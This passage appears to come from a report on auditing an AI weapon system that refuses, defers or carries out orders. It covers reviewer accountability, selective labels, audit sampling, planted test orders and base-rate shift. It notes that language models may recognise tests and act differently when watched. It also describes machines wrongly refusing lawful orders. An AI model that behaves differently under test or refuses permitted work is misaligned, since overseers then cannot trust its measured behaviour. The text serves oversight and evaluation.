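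Reviewers should write their reasons before they learn the outcome, and name a fact that someone else can check, such as two rifles visible in a particular frame. Writing reasons for 1,649 deferrals, at 20 seconds each, would add about nine hours to the 137 hours of reviewing. For urgent orders, reviewers could say their reasons aloud instead.

The record should also cover people who never saw the order. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, proposes a continuous archive of what the system did, the sequence of decisions and the operators' inputs. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for documentation of decisions by commanders and legal advisers as well, in a form that supports independent review. Independent review matters because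 the officers who approved a threshold may also control the log.

Even with a complete log, people must decide who is responsible. Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) likewise treats traces of who contributed what as evidence for deciding who is accountable. For a deferred order, an army can make part of that decision beforehand by naming the officer who answers for the thresholds and putting that name beside the reviewer's in every record.

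## Checking the operating point in use

The officer responsible for the thresholds needs to know whether the machine's error rates in service still match those measured in testing. Estimates from the log are biased because people examine only part of it. Reviewers see every deferred order, and a platoon whose order the machine has refused will probably demand an explanation. But when the machine carries out an order, people may never check whether it was lawful.

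In the example with three outputs, the machine refuses 90 of the 10,000 orders, defers 1,649 and carries out 8,261 without review, 15 of which are unlawful. An army that carefully examined only the refused and deferred orders would find about 85 unlawful ones and conclude that the machine had caught every unlawful order, when it had caught 85%.

### Labels that nobody collects

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on evaluating algorithms, illustrates this kind of gap with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls the same gap at a lender he once advised, which had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved.

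An army can lack labels for both strikes and refusals. Troops may not check who was in the building after a strike, even when they could. People do investigate refusals, but by then the group running towards the bunker has gone and may never be identified. Suppose investigators can settle only 70 of the 90 refusals and find that 24 of those were correct. The share of all refusals that were correct then lies between 27% (24 of 90) and 49% (44 of 90). Narrowing that range requires assuming that the unsettled cases resemble the settled ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when the person deciding may have seen unrecorded information.

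Doctors call a related problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the people with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the five missed cancers come from a tenth of the normal scans, so they represent about 50, while the 50 detected cancers come from three-quarters of the abnormal scans, so they represent about 67. The corrected detection rate is 67/117, or 57%.

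Verification bias does not distort every figure. Alonzo, in a review for the journal *REVSTAT*, shows that the share of positive results that are correct can be estimated without bias if the decision to check depends only on the test result. An army that can determine whether each refused order was unlawful can therefore learn from service that about a third of refusals are correct (30 of 90). Because nearly all the unexamined orders are lawful, it can also estimate the wrongful-refusal rate well by dividing the 60 wrongful refusals by roughly 9,900 lawful orders. To estimate the share of unlawful orders that the machine catches, however, the army must also examine orders that the machine carried out.

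### Auditing the orders carried out

A random audit of 1% of the 8,261 orders would cover 83 of them and find an average of 0.15 unlawful ones. It would have an 86% chance of finding none, and the corrected estimate would then be that the machine catches every unlawful order. If the audit found one, it would count as about 100 unlawful orders, and the estimate would fall to 85/185, or 46%. No result would give an estimate near the true 85%. If the audit found none, the army also could not rule out as many as 300 unlawful orders with 95% confidence.

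Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medicine. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the biopsies raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when checks turn up few misses. This is usual in screening and would be usual for a machine that refuses well.

A random audit would have to cover about 1,500 orders, nearly as many as the reviewers already handle, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 15 unlawful orders. Auditors can do better by concentrating on orders that scored just below the deferral band. Even so, a sample of 83 orders drawn entirely from those with evidence values between 0.5 and 0.97 would contain only 0.5 unlawful orders on average. The table therefore compares three ways to choose a sample of 800 orders.

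| Audit of 800 orders | Value 0.5 to 0.97 | Value 0 to 0.5 | Value below 0 | Unlawful orders expected | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 136 | 184 | 480 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Equal shares | 267 | 267 | 266 | 2.3 | 10 |
| Heavily weighted | 500 | 200 | 100 | 3.5 | 13 |

The heavily weighted audit finds the most unlawful orders but gives the least precise estimate of how many there are. An unlawful order found near the band counts as about three, because the auditors examined 500 of the 1,409 orders there. One found below 0 counts as about 50, so a single discovery can greatly change the estimate. If the army counted every discovery equally, it would wrongly conclude that about 36 unlawful orders had got through. An inspector looking for violations to investigate should use the heavily weighted audit, and one estimating the error rate should spread the audit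 more evenly. Even the most precise of the three audits has a standard error of 10 on a true total of 15.

Gains can be much larger when the score predicts errors better. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided cases into groups and sampled more heavily from the most doubtful cases in each group. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong about 1% of the time, a 100-case audit done this way had about a ninth of the mean squared error of a random one. On a small breast cancer data set, however, weighting by score without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling.

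*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor score wastes effort but does not bias a properly weighted audit, because a human supplies the final label. However, every order must have some chance of selection. If auditors never open the files that look safest, weighting cannot recover the errors there, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that a model can then only extrapolate.

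To use the weights, the auditors must also know why each order entered the sample. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compares corrections that all assume the decision to check depends on the test result. An investigation that starts because villagers report deaths breaks this assumption. The army should still investigate, but it should leave the case out of the audit's estimate and report it separately.

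### Planted orders

Real unlawful orders are rare, so the army can plant fake ones and count how many the machine catches. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, by projecting stored images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from one airport. Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the planted threats. But about a third of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who learns to spot the flaws will score well without getting better at finding guns.

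Language models can also recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), signs of test recognition were 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in ordinary use, but at most 2.6 times as common in simulated deployments. This is a reason to test with altered copies of real orders, mixed into the day's traffic, instead of dramatic new ones. The machine must not be able to fire a live weapon in response, and the safeguard that prevents this must not reveal that the order is a test.

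If the machine recognises a planted order as a test, the result can be biased in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is under test, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. One check is to compare how often the machine mentions being tested when it handles planted and real orders, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for its model. The report cautions that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

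The catch rate on planted orders needs correcting if their mix differs from that of real unlawful orders. Suppose half of 300 planted orders are manifestly unlawful and the machine catches all 150, but it catches only 122 of the 150 subtler ones. The raw catch rate is 91%. If only a fifth of real unlawful orders are manifestly unlawful, the rate in service is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 81%, or 85%, give or take about five percentage points. This estimate is far more precise than any from the audits above, but it covers only the kinds of unlawful order that someone thought to plant. The army must also exclude planted orders from its other counts, since 300 of them would roughly quadruple the apparent base rate of unlawful orders.

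Planted orders that reach the human reviewers change the performance they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding displays that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find more of the other Ts, with almost no false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit was largely limited to targets resembling the planted ones. Reviewers who keep seeing planted orders to attack hospitals may likewise get better at catching such orders, but no better at catching anything else. Their measured error rates would then hold only while the planting continued.

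### When the base rate changes

If the share of unlawful orders rises from 1% to 5%, the best threshold for a machine without a reviewer falls from 1.80 to 0.97, given W = 20 and R = 1. If the threshold stays at 1.80, the machine carries out 210 of the 500 unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 342 lawful ones. Weighted by W and R, these errors total about 4,550. At 0.97 the machine would carry out 76 unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 1,567 lawful ones, for a weighted total of about 3,090.

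With a reviewer, the limits of the deferral band stay at 0.9% and 17%, but reaching them now takes less evidence. The machine should defer nearly 4,000 orders instead of 1,649, so the army needs more than twice as many reviewer hours. If the army leaves the machine unchanged, about 75 unlawful orders go through without review instead of about 16.

Few people can notice the change. A platoon sees only its own orders, and the machine gets no feedback on which of its decisions were right. Reviewers are the most likely to notice, because the unlawful share of the orders they receive rises from one in 30 to about one in seven. The fallible reviewer in the example would block 16% of deferred orders instead of 7%. On a shift of 96 orders, that is 15 or 16 blocked orders instead of seven, which one person might dismiss as an unusual day. Someone who pooled the logs of all shifts would notice the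 change much sooner.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe ways to estimate a changed base rate without new labels. The simplest works back from known error rates. If the machine refuses a share s of all orders, then

base rate = (s − F)/(H − F)

At a threshold of 1.80, H is 0.579 and F is 0.036, so if refusals rise from 4.1% to 6.3% of orders, the formula gives a base rate of 5%. Another method adjusts every order's probability to a trial base rate, uses the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next trial value, and repeats until the value settles. Zhang and colleagues' method did better on standard image sets, but it counts each case under its more likely label. At the original base rate, only about 15 of the 10,000 orders are more likely than not to be unlawful, so their method would probably miss most of the 100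 unlawful orders.

All these methods rely on known error rates. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that these remain good estimates only if lawful and unlawful orders each produce the same evidence as before. A dirty lens that raised F from 3.6% to 5.8% would increase refusals to 6.3% with no change in the base rate, but so would a rise in the base rate to 5%. Examining the refused orders can show which has happened. About 46% of refusals will be correct if the base rate has risen, and about 9% if the lens is dirty.

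An army-wide average can also hide a problem in one unit. If 80% of the orders in one unit out of 20 became unlawful while the rate in the others stayed at 1%, the average would be about 5%. Lowering the threshold for every unit would then cause more wrongful refusals in the other 19 because of one commander. Someone other than that commander should also receive the unit's figures.

### An opponent who influences the evidence

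A changed base rate is relatively easy to correct for, because Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities. *Shift Happens* (2021) contrasts this with a change in the relationship between evidence and class, which is generally hard to adapt to because the new relationship is unknown. An opponent who can influence what the machine perceives causes this harder kind of change. An enemy will usually want lawful attacks to look unlawful so that the machine refuses them, while someone giving unlawful orders will want those orders to look lawful. Both kinds of deception push the two curves together, which lowers d′ and flattens the ROC curve.

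If d′ falls from 2 to 1, a machine without a reviewer has these options.

| | d′ | Correct refusals (of 100) | Wrongful refusals (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interference | 2 | 58 | 356 |
| Same wrongful-refusal rate | 1 | 21 | 356 |
| Same correct-refusal rate | 1 | 58 | 2,099 |
| Lowest total cost | 1 | 14 | 177 |

Changing the threshold can't restore the performance in the first row. With the interference, the lowest total cost at any threshold is about 1,905, compared with 1,197 before the interference and 2,000 for a machine that carries out every order. Recovering the lost discrimination requires evidence that the opponent can't influence, such as a second kind of sensor or a report from troops near the target.

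Average error rates can hide this kind of interference, because an opponent may affect only the few orders that matter most. If an opponent makes an unlawful order look thoroughly lawful, the order will also be among the safest-looking files, which a heavily weighted audit rarely checks.

### When to measure again

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's operational environment, data inputs and use. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, it also requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Instructions are not on that list. Rewording a system prompt can move a refusal threshold, but officials might not regard it as a change of algorithm, so the list for a machine that can refuse orders needs to be more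 specific.

| Event | What may have changed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model update, including retraining or compression | Discrimination, threshold and calibration | Both error rates and calibration |
| Changed instructions | Mainly the threshold | Both error rates |
| New theatre or type of mission | Base rate, evidence and calibration | All three, on local orders |
| New, repaired or relocated sensors | Discrimination, and how far checks share errors | Both error rates, with the new data |
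| New reviewers or a heavier workload | The reviewers' error rates | Their decisions on deferred test orders |
| Signs that an opponent is adapting | Discrimination | Both error rates, on recent kinds of order |
| Unexplained rise or fall in refusals | Any of these | A sample of refused orders first |

After a model update, engineers may want to save time by running the new version on old logs. If it would refuse 40 orders that the old version carried out unexamined, engineers can't tell from the logs alone whether those refusals would be correct. An army can often go back and examine those orders, whereas D'Amour's lender could never learn what would have happened to a loan it had denied.

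A regular report to a commander or inspector should cover both kinds of error. The US directive itself says that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. For each theatre, and for each unit where the numbers allow, the report should give:

- the number of orders received, carried out, deferred and refused, with planted orders excluded
- the share of refusals that proved correct, and the number that investigators could not settle
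- the wrongful-refusal rate
- the share of planted unlawful orders that the machine caught, corrected for their mix, with a confidence interval
- the estimated number of unlawful orders carried out, with an upper limit, and how the auditors chose their sample
- the estimated base rate, and the base rate assumed when the thresholds were set
- the reviewers' error rates, their average wait, and the share of deferrals that expired
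- the thresholds and costs in force, and the officer who approved them
- the date of the last full measurement, and every event in the table since then.
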